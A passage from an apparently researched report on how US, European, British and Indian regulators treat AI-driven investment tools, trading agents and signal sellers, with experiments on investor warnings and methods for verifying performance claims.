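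Some messages that increase trading are good for customers, such as a reminder to make a monthly purchase of an index fund. The SEC discussed a similar case, in which software tells customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning money. The message is tied to the firm's revenue, but it may still stop people from selling in a panic, so the firm could reasonably keep using it. Brokers would have had to make many such judgements without a numerical test from the SEC.

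Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's main conduct rule for brokers, applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. A notification such as "a stock you follow is moving fast" may not be a recommendation, so existing law might not cover it at all. This gap was the best argument for a new rule. Experiments on app design can test how much such notifications change behaviour.

### Objections and replies

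The SEC had recorded 53 comments on its proposed rule when the comment period closed in October 2023, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*. Most came from industry opponents, while consumer advocates supported the rule.

Many opponents thought the rule was far too broad. Mondaq's *Broker-Dealers and Advisers Beware* warned that the definitions could cover almost every interaction with a retail customer. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected that the rule would cover marketing, research and investor education, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

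The SEC had chosen broad definitions so that the rule would not become outdated, and it expected simple tools to need only simple tests. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise only the conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors'. This answers part of the objection, but a firm would still have had to document every harmless spreadsheet it used to advise clients. The SEC also considered limiting the rule to brokers' interactions that are not recommendations. That version would have covered the notification but left out most of the software that worried the industry.

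The paperwork would have burdened small firms most. Suppose an adviser with 200 clients uses 40 covered tools, and each takes 20 hours a year to test and document. That is 800 hours a year, or four hours per client. A broker with ten million customers might spend a hundred times as many hours and still need less than a minute per customer. Its software can also harm far more people, so the work is easier to justify.

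Opponents also argued that firms already had a duty to put customers first. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, replied in the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that the proposal built on existing legal standards and would help ensure that firms met them. The proposal overlapped considerably with the existing duties of advisers, whose duty of loyalty already covers the whole relationship with a client, but much less with those of brokers, because Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to prompts that contain no recommendation. The SEC acknowledged that investors would benefit less where firms were already dealing with their conflicts of interest.

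The dispute over disclosure had begun by 2021, when Robinhood told the SEC that the existing rules rest on the principle that investors can handle conflicts of interest if firms disclose them adequately. The SEC's point about complexity is a weak reply in the notification example, because the broker could explain the conflict in one sentence: "We earn money when you trade, and we choose messages that make you trade more." The psychological point is stronger, because a customer can understand that sentence and still open the app when a notification arrives.

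SEC Commissioner Uyeda (2023) did not support the proposal. He criticised the idea that a vague reference in a request for comment gives the public enough notice of what a final rule might contain. The proposal left many questions open, including whether to require technology whose outputs can be explained and whether to cover more advisers.

### What applies after the withdrawal

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, nearly all from Gensler's time. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said that it does not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act. A future commission would therefore need a new draft and a new round of comments before it could adopt a rule.

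Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive. It can address some of the firm's own conflicts of interest by disclosing them, but it must reduce those that affect individual employees and may not hold sales contests for specific securities. These duties apply whether a person or an AI model produces the recommendation.

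Robinhood argued in its 2021 letter that the rule does not apply to a business like its own, where customers choose their own trades. Its app did not yet offer AI agents that can suggest trades.

An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve its clients' interests and not put its own first. It can handle many conflicts through full disclosure and the client's informed consent. If a model is so complex that clients can't understand the conflict, the adviser must reduce or eliminate that conflict. Existing law already requires advisers to do part of what the SEC proposed.

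Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, supervised by the SEC. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI that created no new duties. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the section's main point, that the rules apply "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool".

Even so, existing rules impose duties on brokers that offer chatbots or investment simulation tools, and anonymous signal channels fulfil none of them. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) notes that a chatbot's answers may count as communications with retail customers, which the firm must review and keep. FINRA also requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced. A broker that offers a tool to simulate how investments might turn out must explain the method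 and its limits, and disclose whether the tool favours certain securities.

The 2025 report was also FINRA's first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A follow-up post, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, described agents that devise trading strategies and execute them with varying amounts of human oversight. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the post to late January, about two months before Public began rolling out its agents. FINRA asked firms to share their experience for use in future guidance.

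In May 2026, SEC chairman Atkins said it was a mistake to treat AI as a break with history that requires an entirely new regulatory regime, but he acknowledged that errors could spread quickly if many firms used the same tools. His specific plans concerned crypto software, including how the legal definitions of broker and dealer apply to it.

In June, Representatives Foster and Sherman wrote to the SEC, urging it to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal. They also asked whether the SEC required or recommended any safeguards for AI agents, such as limits on funding and order size, and requested answers by July 31.

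### How Europe, Britain and India differ

The European Union has no special conflict rule for predictive technology either. In May 2024, ESMA issued guidance telling firms that their existing duties under MiFID II apply in full when they use AI with retail clients, and that management remains responsible for decisions whether people or software make them. The guidance also covers employees' use of outside tools such as ChatGPT, even without their managers' approval. MiFID II's general duty to act in clients' best interests applies to executing orders as well as to advice, so a European regulator could object to the notification without first showing that it was a recommendation.

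Britain's FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on its Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023 and requires firms to avoid causing retail customers foreseeable harm. If a broker's own data showed that a message led customers into costly trades, the FCA could ask why the broker kept sending it. The duty addresses the same problem as the SEC's proposal without defining a technology. But it applies only to firms the FCA supervises, so it does not cover unlicensed Telegram channels.

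India went further with the algorithms themselves. Under SEBI's framework of February 2025, brokers need a stock exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to retail customers, and its orders carry an identifier so that the exchange can trace them. The framework distinguishes two kinds of algorithm:

| | "White box" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | The logic, in enough detail to replicate it | Not the logic |
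| Example | Buy when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average | A neural network that outputs "buy" or "sell" |
| Extra duties for the provider | None of those for black boxes | Register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm |
| If the logic changes | No new research report | Register the algorithm again, with a new report |

A trading bot that runs on a language model would almost certainly be a black box. A provider that switches to a newer model every few months might have to register the bot again each time, if SEBI treats the switch as a change in logic. These registrations would create a record of which version customers were using, and American sellers don't have to provide such a record.

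Customers can learn what they are buying from the disclosed logic, but not whether it makes money. The moving-average rule in the table is completely transparent and may still be worthless. A research report doesn't prove that a black box works either. SEBI has a separate agency, PaRRVA, for checking performance claims.

### Is a chatbot that names stocks giving advice?

If a user asks a general chatbot for five cheap bank shares, the list it gives resembles a page from a stock-picking newsletter. A list of five shares is much closer to what a financial adviser provides when the user has written that she is 58, has $40,000 and wants to retire at 65, and has asked what to buy.

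US law is unclear on both. The developer may charge $20 a month, but users pay for help with everything from recipes to computer code. The developer could argue that its business is selling software, not advising on securities, and that any advice about shares is a small part of that business.

A 1987 interpretation by SEC staff weakens that argument. The staff said a person can be in the business of advising without charging separately for it, if he gives specific advice about securities more than rarely. A popular chatbot may do this thousands of times a day. The publisher exclusion covers only impersonal advice, so it fits the second answer poorly. It may not fit the first either, because a chatbot replies on request rather than publishing on a regular schedule.

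If regulators applied the definition literally, every developer of a general chatbot might have to register or make its model refuse such questions. Refusal would protect some users from bad tips but deprive others of useful explanations, which users request far more often than tips. Distinguishing general information from personal recommendations would be more practical, though a chatbot can move from one to the other when a user adds one sentence about her savings.

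European law generally requires a licence to give personal recommendations. British law can reach further against unlicensed businesses, because advice on the merits of buying a particular share may count as regulated advice even if it isn't personal. It is unclear how these rules apply to a model that generates an answer for each user.

The legal duties attached to a recommendation can depend on who provides it. A broker whose app uses a model to recommend a share has to comply with Regulation Best Interest and FINRA's rules, but if the customer asks the same model on its developer's website, perhaps nobody owes her those duties. This difference may help explain why so many respondents in the FCA's survey were wrong about whether AI-generated financial information is regulated.

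### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reviewed the terms at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The review is introduced with the case of Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading bot built by an OpenAI employee. In February 2026, days after it was built, the bot was supposed to send a stranger a small tip but sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account.

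Public's terms make customers solely responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them and for checking an agent's instructions before activating the agent. The terms for SoFi's service, which the company Composer provides, treat the customer as making the final decision on every trade.

Suppose a customer tells her agent to sell 10 of her 100 shares in a company, and it sells all 100 at $50. By the time she notices, the price is $54, so buying back the other 90 costs her $360 more than the agent got for them. She has several places to look for compensation:

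- **The broker.** It correctly executed the order it received. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That would help her prove the mistake, but under the terms she still bears the loss.
- **The developer of the model.** Its terms of use will probably exclude liability for such losses, and she may have trouble proving that the model was at fault rather than her wording.
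- **The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC).** It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including $250,000 in cash, if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover bad trades or bad advice.

American securities law voids clauses in a broker's terms that waive the broker's duty to comply with the law. If the broker's own software recommended an unsuitable trade, the customer could still bring a claim under the rules on recommendations, probably in arbitration. The broker also remains responsible if its systems turn an order for 10 shares into one for 100.

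The hard cases lie between these two. Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy doesn't settle who "deploys" an agent that the customer chose and connected. Foster and Sherman asked whether a customer's use of a third-party agent changes a broker's obligations at all. A broker has a weaker argument that it didn't deploy the agent if it built the agent into its own app and selected the models that customers can use, as Robinhood began to do in September, after Finder's review.

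When an outside provider's algorithm trades through a broker in India, the securities regulator, SEBI, treats the broker as the principal and the provider as its agent, and makes the broker responsible for handling complaints. Customers therefore know which regulated firm has to deal with their complaint, though they may still not get their money back. The rule may also lead cautious brokers to offer fewer algorithms.

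### Sellers the proposal would have missed

The 2023 proposal would have affected large brokers' apps most and signal services least. The table assumes that each seller uses covered technology.

| Seller | Would the proposal have applied? |
|---|---|
| Broker whose app sends notifications to customers | Yes, with or without a recommendation |
| Robo-adviser registered with the SEC | Yes |
| Adviser registered only with a state | No |
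| "Exempt reporting adviser" | No |
| Signal channel that qualifies for the publisher exclusion | No |
| Unregistered channel that gives personal advice on shares | Only if it should have registered with the SEC |
| Futures signal service, with no SEC-regulated business | No |
| Developer of a general chatbot | Only if it is a broker or should have registered with the SEC |

The SEC knew about some of these gaps and asked for comments on whether the rule should include state-registered and exempt reporting advisers. One of the WhatsApp clubs in the Morocoin case had filed as an exempt reporting adviser, and the rule would not have covered it even if the filing had been truthful. Unregistered channels that give personal advice usually manage no money, and advisers that small generally register with a state, so the rule would not have covered many of them either, even if they had broken the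 law by not registering.

Unregistered sellers can have a worse version of the broker's conflict in the notification example. A channel that a broker pays per trade also earns more when its followers trade more, and its signals specify exactly what to buy, which is more direct than the hint in the notification. The proposal covered communications on a registered broker's behalf, so the SEC might have been able to hold the paying broker responsible if it was American, but many channels send their followers to offshore brokers.

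The proposal also wouldn't have required anyone to show that a signal works. For example, software that picked shares at random for subscribers paying a flat $50 a month wouldn't factor in the seller's interests, so the picks themselves would probably involve no conflict. Even a fully registered seller could have tested and documented that software, then continued to sell its worthless signals.

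## What experiments show about warnings and disclosure

The SEC went beyond disclosure in 2023 partly because telling customers about a problem may not protect them. The experiments below test this by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing what people do. The usual warning about past performance had almost no effect. Specific instructions and labels on suspicious offers had larger effects, though mostly on decisions about small or hypothetical sums.

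### Advice from a person, an AI tool or both

In *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, tested whether people follow AI advice as readily as human advice. In the experiment, 7,771 Canadian adults divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. Based on their answers to three questions about age, plans and attitude to risk, the researchers classed them as conservative, balanced or growth investors. Most then received a suggested split from a human adviser, an AI tool, or a human adviser using an AI tool, while a control group received no suggestion. Some suggestions were sound, but others, such as 75 percent in shares for a conservative investor, clearly broke accepted principles.

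People followed all three sources about equally. Those who heard from Alex with the AI tool stayed closest to the suggestion, about $404 closer than those who heard from Alex alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the source made no difference, was 0.037, above the 0.0125 threshold the researchers used because they were making four comparisons. The gap between Kai and Alex alone was smaller.

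Bad advice also influenced people. Conservative investors in the control group put an average of 35 percent of the money in shares. Those given the unsound advice to invest 75 percent put in 45 percent, a quarter of the way towards the suggested figure, and so had an extra $2,000 at risk.

The OSC found that people deviated 74 percent less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. This may reflect what people already preferred rather than an ability to recognise good advice, because growth investors without any advice put 57 percent in shares, which is closer to the sound suggestion of 80 percent than to the unsound 15. An earlier wave of the experiment also suggests that people mostly followed advice they already agreed with. In that wave, the unsound suggestions put 20 percent in cash, about what people wanted anyway, and participants followed them more closely than the sound ones.

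People's stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. They reported slightly less trust in unsound advice from the AI tool than in sound advice from Alex, the human adviser, but they followed unsound advice from either source to a similar degree. Alex was only a name and a short introduction on a screen, so people might more closely follow an adviser they had known for years.

### Scam posts improved with AI

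The OSC's second experiment, reported in *Scams and Effective Countermeasures* (2024), had 2,010 Canadians divide a simulated $10,000 among six investments on a mock social media feed, three legitimate and three scams. One group saw conventional scams with spelling mistakes and clumsy formatting. For the other three groups, the researchers used cheap AI tools to improve the scams. They rewrote one post, turned another into an offer of an AI trading algorithm, and added a generated video of a supposed expert to the third.

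Two of these groups also got help. One first saw a post that appeared to come from a regulator, with an example of a scam and a list of warning signs, which the researchers call inoculation. The other had a simulated browser plug-in that put a red or yellow label on each scam, with an estimate of how likely it was to be fraudulent.

| Group | People | Average put into scams | Average portfolio after a simulated year |
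|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 | $6,485 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 | $5,373 |
| AI-enhanced scams, inoculation first | 511 | $4,771 | $6,014 |
| AI-enhanced scams, with labels | 489 | $3,682 | $7,266 |

AI enhancement raised the amount put into scams by 22 percent. Inoculation reduced the amount by 10 percent and the labels by 31 percent. The labels also reduced the share of people who put money into at least one scam by 18 percent, compared with 4 percent for inoculation.

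The dollar amounts are a poor guide to real losses, because participants had to invest everything and half the posts were scams. A person who split the money evenly would have put $5,000 into scams even if none of the posts had persuaded them. The differences between groups are more informative, but the 22 percent difference combines the effects of better writing, a video and the promise of AI trading. We can't tell how much of it came from that promise, which is the claim a signal seller would make.

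The simulated plug-in caught every scam, which a real one would not. It also put a yellow label on one legitimate investment. Based on the OSC's averages, that investment received about $1,060, while the two legitimate ones without labels received about $2,630 each. Some of the gap may reflect what the three posts offered, but false alarms could reduce honest sellers' business. Missed scams could be worse for buyers. In research on news headlines cited by the OSC, people found unlabelled false stories more believable when other stories carried warnings.

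Who issues a label may matter too. In a 2020 American study that the OSC reviewed, labels from an AI fact-checker reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 22 percent, and labels from fact-checking journalists by 43 percent. The study was about news, so the figures may not apply to investments.

### Why the standard disclaimer fails

Advertisements for American mutual funds usually warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results". Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, found this disclaimer "completely ineffective". It did not reduce people's willingness to invest in the advertised fund or the returns they expected from it. A stronger version, which explained that funds with high returns generally do not keep outperforming, worked much better. According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual fund ads called misleading*, the participants were more than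 500 students, and even the stronger warning did not fully dissuade them.

People may read the standard disclaimer and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) showed 167 people advertisements for two funds with the same average return, one of which had risen steadily. The preference for the rising fund was 5.60 on a nine-point scale when the record covered four quarters and 7.04 when it covered eleven. The disclaimer made no difference, although 81 percent of those who saw it later recognised it. Most participants took it to mean that past performance is a helpful but uncertain guide, and they were much less likely to conclude that past performance is irrelevant.

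Even when a signal seller publishes the disclaimer in full, buyers may still treat a long run of lucky wins as evidence of skill.

Johnson and colleagues then tested a stronger warning, which told people that, according to scientific research, funds can't beat luck and their past performance is irrelevant. Among 120 people, the stated likelihood of buying a fund was 5.68 out of nine with this warning, compared with 6.59 with the standard one. In another test, 70 people divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a fund with a long record of gains and one with a shorter record. The average amount in the first fund fell from $604 to $541 with the stronger warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. A warning can therefore have a clearer effect on people's stated willingness to invest than on how they allocate money between funds.

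In three experiments, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, asked 1,600 Americans to choose between a low-fee and a high-fee fund and paid them according to their results. Each participant chose 60 times and saw the returns after each choice. Both funds followed the S&P 500 with random variation, so the low-fee fund was the better choice. Some participants saw no disclaimer and some saw the standard one. In two of the experiments, a third group read that some people go by past performance, but "funds with low fees have the highest future results".

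| Participants and funds | No disclaimer | Standard disclaimer | Specific disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors choosing index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Investors choosing actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Non-investors choosing index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The table gives the share of choices that went to the cheap fund. The standard disclaimer had no overall effect in any experiment, and it led participants with low financial literacy to choose slightly worse. The specific disclaimer helped most among people who had never invested in shares. Experience helped much less, as choices of the cheap fund rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points over the 60 rounds.

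The same sentence had less effect when past returns strongly favored the wrong fund. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker gave 1,003 Americans one choice among four funds, in which the most expensive fund also had the highest past return. With the standard disclaimer, 12.3 percent picked the cheapest fund, compared with 20.7 percent with the specific one. That is a large relative improvement, but random choice would have produced 25 percent.

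Stating a cost in dollars can also help, though the effect may be small. *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) describes an experiment that offered Harvard staff four funds, all tracking the S&P 500, and paid some participants according to their portfolios' later returns. Even when the researchers made the fees prominent, more than 80 percent of participants did not put everything in the cheapest fund. Newall and Parker report that converting the fees into dollars reduced the average fee on $10,000 from $456 to $432, when the lowest possible was $310. In their own second experiment, showing the cost over ten years made people more sensitive to fees, even when past returns were high.

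An equivalent warning for a signal service might be that a $99 monthly subscription costs 23.8 percent of a $5,000 account each year. But the instruction to choose low fees worked partly because it was simple and right for nearly every fund in the experiments. A warning about signals can't identify a good one so easily, because a cheap signal may be as worthless as an expensive one.

### When a seller admits a conflict of interest

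Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the customer worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people did not discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the bias. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt that fair warning made exaggeration more acceptable, and because they exaggerated further to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined both mechanisms again.

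Suppose a token is worth $50 and a channel owner earns a commission if followers buy it. Without disclosure, he calls it worth $55 and they believe him. After disclosing the commission, he calls it worth $60. If they subtract $3 to allow for his bias, they value the token at $57 and overpay by $7 instead of $5. Disclosure would have helped them only if they had subtracted more than $5.

Results from later experiments differ on how often this happens. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Outside the laboratory, bias is often unintentional, which makes it harder to judge. A channel owner may sincerely believe in his signals while a broker pays him to keep followers trading, so a follower who looks for dishonesty may find none.

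Green and Armstrong's review of 18 experiments makes a stronger case against compulsory disclaimers. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18 experiments and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. The review covered consumer advertising in general. Its results are a good reason to test a message before requiring it, but they don't mean that every warning is useless, since the fund experiments show that better wording can improve decisions.

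Disclosure might also help without changing customers' behaviour. A firm that would be embarrassed to publish a commission may decide not to accept it, and journalists or regulators can use what firms disclose. An experiment that measures only how customers react will miss these benefits.

### Loss warnings and extra steps

The British experiments on warnings for contracts for difference measured understanding, not trading, so they don't show whether stating the percentage of customers who lose money discourages trading more than a general disclaimer does. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, showed internet users a fictional product in a social media advertisement and on a web page. A proposed new warning on the page improved accuracy on two of three measures of understanding. A new warning in the advertisement improved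 accuracy on only one, and added nothing if the page already had the new version.

*Blackbird's alarm call or nightingale's lullaby?* (2018), a related study by the same researchers, found that a more readable warning on the web page improved understanding, but a more readable tweet made no significant difference. A seller's short posts may therefore be a poor place to explain a complicated risk, although many customers first see the product there.

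Firms also have to display the warnings properly. *Trading is a losing game*, an audit of the demo versions of Britain's 14 most popular apps for these contracts, found that 31.6 percent of risk warnings did not meet the regulator's standards. Experiments with clear, prominent warnings provide little evidence about the effect of warnings that customers have to search for.

*Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) describes three larger experiments by the FCA. The first, with 6,618 people, tested warnings in bold type on a red background that investors could lose all their money. All the new versions improved understanding compared with "your capital is at risk", but none was clearly best. People also became less likely to recommend the investment to a friend.

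The second experiment, with 4,008 people, added steps meant to slow customers down, such as boxes to tick and blanks to fill in. Understanding improved, mainly because of a question-and-answer summary of the risks, and the extra steps contributed little.

Extra steps had a larger effect in the third experiment, in which 8,094 people could declare themselves wealthy or experienced enough to buy certain risky products. A separate survey suggested that about 16 percent should have qualified, but more than half of the control group claimed to. Asking people to tick the criteria they met and to write down supporting evidence reduced false claims, though the share claiming to qualify remained well above 16 percent. The request for evidence also led some people to abandon the experiment, and only 77 percent completed that version. The request may have deterred qualified buyers who disliked paperwork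 as well as careless ones.

A warning that reduces investment doesn't always help investors. TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024), from a British industry body, tested a more balanced message that mentioned long-run returns as well as risk. The message raised the amount invested by 21 percent among women and 7 percent among men. TISA's members benefit when people invest more, but the concern is reasonable, because a warning that deterred people from index funds as much as from daily leveraged trades could leave them with too much in cash.

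### Notifications and prizes in trading apps

Brokers can also influence customers through app features, which make no claims that a disclaimer could correct. In the FCA's *Digital engagement practices* (2024), more than 9,000 people used an experimental trading app with flashing prices, push notifications, a leaderboard of traders, or points toward a prize draw. Notifications increased the number of trades by 11 percent and the prize draw by 12 percent, according to Finextra's *Trading app gamification can increase risk taking*. They also raised the proportion of trades in risky investments by 8 and 6 percent, respectively. The effects were larger for women, younger people and those with little financial knowledge.

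These effects are much smaller than the one in the earlier example, where a broker's notification more than doubled trading. If a million customers make 20,000 trades a week, an 11 percent increase adds 2,200 trades, compared with 30,000 in that example. But a broker can send notifications for years at almost no cost, and software that tests thousands of versions may find more effective ones than the FCA did.

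Investment Executive reports that the FCA believed it was the first to test how flashing prices, leaderboards and this kind of prize draw affect trading, so the results need repeating. *Playing the market*, a later FCA study, examined real customers' trading records from several platforms. Apps with more of these features had younger, poorer users who traded more and often earned lower returns, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*. That fits the experiment but doesn't confirm it, because people who already want to trade frequently may choose such apps.

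### Which kind of warning changes behaviour

The table compares different kinds of warning. The percentages measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Kind of message | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, non-investors | Choices of the cheap fund: 65.9% without it, 66.3% with it |
| Specific instruction | The same | 65.9% without it, 89.4% with it |
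| Specific number | Choi and colleagues, fees in dollars | Average fee fell from $456 to $432 |
| Training just before exposure | OSC, AI-enhanced scams | 10% less money put into scams |
| Label on the offer | The same | 31% less money put into scams |
| Letter after a payment | Western Australia, cited by the OSC | 73% stopped sending money |

People forget training. The OSC cites an American study in which videos reduced willingness to invest in frauds by 44 percent. The effect faded over six months, though a reminder strengthened it. In another study, interactive training improved people's ability to spot scams by 5 to 15 percent, but the benefit had disappeared ten days later. People with more financial knowledge also tend to gain more from such education, so it may be least effective for the people who need it.

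The Australian letters are the only item in the table that concerns people losing their own savings. From 2013 to 2017, the state government looked for suspicious transfers and wrote to the senders, explaining why they might be victims. Besides the 73 percent who stopped sending money, 13 percent sent less. This is encouraging, but some would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or become suspicious. A comparison with similar people who got no letter would show how many. The letters arrived after the first payments. A bank that warned customers before a transfer might prevent more losses, or it might find them harder to convince while they still believed in the profits on their screens.

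### Hypothetical money and paid volunteers

Participants in most of these experiments risked little or nothing. Newall and Parker offered a bonus of up to 10 cents, and Weiss-Cohen and colleagues paid an average bonus of $4.30. People may take more care with their savings than with simulated cash, in which case the experiments exaggerate how easily a scam persuades them. But real hopes and debts could make people easier to persuade.

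The results probably overstate how well warnings work, because participants in a paid study read pages that someone on a phone may scroll past. Mercer and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably true of their study.

The experiments are also much shorter than a real sale. Half the participants in the OSC's scam experiment finished within five and a half minutes. In the alleged Morocoin fraud, the operators won members' trust before asking for deposits. A label that works on a stranger's post might have little effect when the pitch comes from someone the customer trusts, especially if that person has told her to expect the warning.

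Brokers could get better evidence by randomly assigning warnings to real customers and recording their deposits, trades and results after costs. A broker would need about 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 18 percent in the share of new customers who make a leveraged trade. The largest brokers could easily recruit that many, but they would be testing a message that might reduce their income.

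## How performance claims can be verified, and what happened when India tried

Buyers tend to treat a good track record as evidence of skill even when a disclaimer warns them not to. A regulator or an independent firm could check the record, but it would need to know when the seller issued each signal, whether the record includes every signal, what prices customers could have got, and how much was left after fees. Most existing methods cover only one or two of these points.

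### American rules on advertised returns

The SEC's Marketing Rule limits which performance figures an adviser may publish, but it doesn't require anyone to check them first. *Investment Adviser Marketing*, the 2020 release adopting the rule, deals separately with net, extracted and hypothetical performance.

An adviser who advertises a return before fees must show net performance, the return after fees, at least as prominently and for the same period. For most portfolios, the adviser must also show results for the past one, five and ten years, or since launch if the portfolio is younger. This prevents an adviser from starting the chart the day after a large loss. A percentage fee is easy to deduct, but a flat subscription takes a smaller share of a large account, so a seller can make the net return look better by assuming a large account.

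Extracted performance is the return on some of the investments in a portfolio. Suppose a portfolio gained 4 percent, while the five shares in it that an AI model picked gained 30 percent. The adviser may advertise the 30 percent only if it provides the whole portfolio's result or offers to do so promptly. An offer is weak protection because a customer impressed by the 30 percent may not ask for the full result. The adviser must normally also show the extracted return after fees. Since March 2025, SEC staff have accepted the before-fee figure alone if the adviser shows the whole portfolio's returns, before and after fees, at least as prominently.

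Hypothetical performance, such as a backtest, must meet stricter conditions. The adviser needs policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely circumstances and goals of the people who will see them, and must explain the assumptions and risks. The SEC expected this to rule out most advertising of backtests to the general public, which is why it took action against Global Predictions for such advertising.

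Advisers must keep records that support their performance figures, but SEC examiners may not ask for them until years later, if at all. The Marketing Rule also doesn't apply to the many signal sellers who qualify for the publisher exclusion.

The CFTC, by contrast, lets advisors on futures and leveraged currency trading show simulated results to anyone, but they must print a prescribed statement next to the results, even if they are exempt from registration. The statement warns that simulated trading programs are "designed with the benefit of hindsight" and that real accounts may not get similar results. The warning is accurate, but its wording is the same whether the seller tested one strategy or a thousand. General disclaimers of this kind had almost no effect in the experiments on fund buyers.

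### Verified firms and linked accounts

Large fund managers often follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code from CFA Institute, a professional association for investment managers and analysts. A firm that claims to comply must group accounts with similar strategies into "composites", and every fee-paying account it has authority to trade must be in at least one. If a composite contains ten equal-sized accounts, and one gains 20 percent while the other nine gain 3 percent each, the firm has to report 4.7 percent. It can't drop an account from past results after the client leaves.

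A firm can hire an independent verifier to check whether it has suitable policies for calculating and presenting returns and follows them throughout the business. This check doesn't establish that the figures in any particular report are correct, which requires a separate examination of the composite.

GIPS prevents a firm from hiding its clients' worst accounts, but it doesn't require the firm to include accounts that pay no fee. A firm can therefore try several strategies with its own money and market only those that do well. Most signal sellers can't use GIPS because they have no authority to trade anyone's account, so a Telegram channel's claim to be "GIPS verified" is almost certainly false.

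Small sellers can more easily use tracking websites such as Myfxbook. The seller gives the website read-only access to a trading account, and the website publishes the trades and calculates the returns. This is much better evidence than a screenshot because the data come from the broker's server and include the prices and costs the seller paid. But a dishonest broker can put false trades on its server, so a linked account at an unknown offshore broker is weak evidence. A buyer also needs to check that the account holds real money and that the return includes losses on open trades.

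The seller can also choose which account to link to the tracker. He can open two accounts and bet on a rise in the euro in one and a fall in the other. One account's gain roughly offsets the other's loss, so he pays little more than the trading costs. He then links the account that gained. With more accounts, he can repeat this until one has a long winning record, and the tracker will correctly show that every trade in it was real.

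### Fixing a signal in advance with a hash

A seller can prove that he wrote a signal before the price moved without giving it away to people who haven't paid. To do this, he uses a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of fixed length called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. There is no known practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The method works as follows:

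1. The seller writes out the whole signal, such as "Signal 41: buy Apple at $250, target $265, stop $242, expires Friday", and adds a long random string.
2. He runs this text through the hash function.
3. He publishes the hash somewhere that records the time and that he can't edit later, such as a public blockchain. Subscribers get the signal itself, while everyone else sees only the hash.
4. After the trade closes, he publishes the text and the random string.
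5. Anyone can now run the text through the same function. If the result matches the published hash, the seller must have had the text by the recorded time. The buyer can then compare the signal with market prices.

The random string is necessary because signals are short and easy to guess. If a signal were only an instruction to buy or sell one of 500 shares, there would be 1,000 possible messages. An outsider could hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matched.

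The recorded time also has to be precise enough for the strategy. The timestamp on a block of Bitcoin transactions can be wrong by an hour or more. That hardly matters for a monthly share pick, but it would let a seller claim to have predicted a price move that had happened ten minutes earlier.

Hashing prevents the kind of backdating that the FTC alleged against WealthPress. It can't show that an AI model produced the signal or that followers could have bought at $250, and it doesn't force the seller to reveal his losing signals. He could publish 20 hashes, reveal only the 12 winning signals and advertise a perfect record. Numbering the signals and including each hash in the next message would expose the gaps, and buyers could count every unrevealed signal as a loss. But this only covers one series of signals, and the seller could start others.

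### Sixty-four coin-flip strategies

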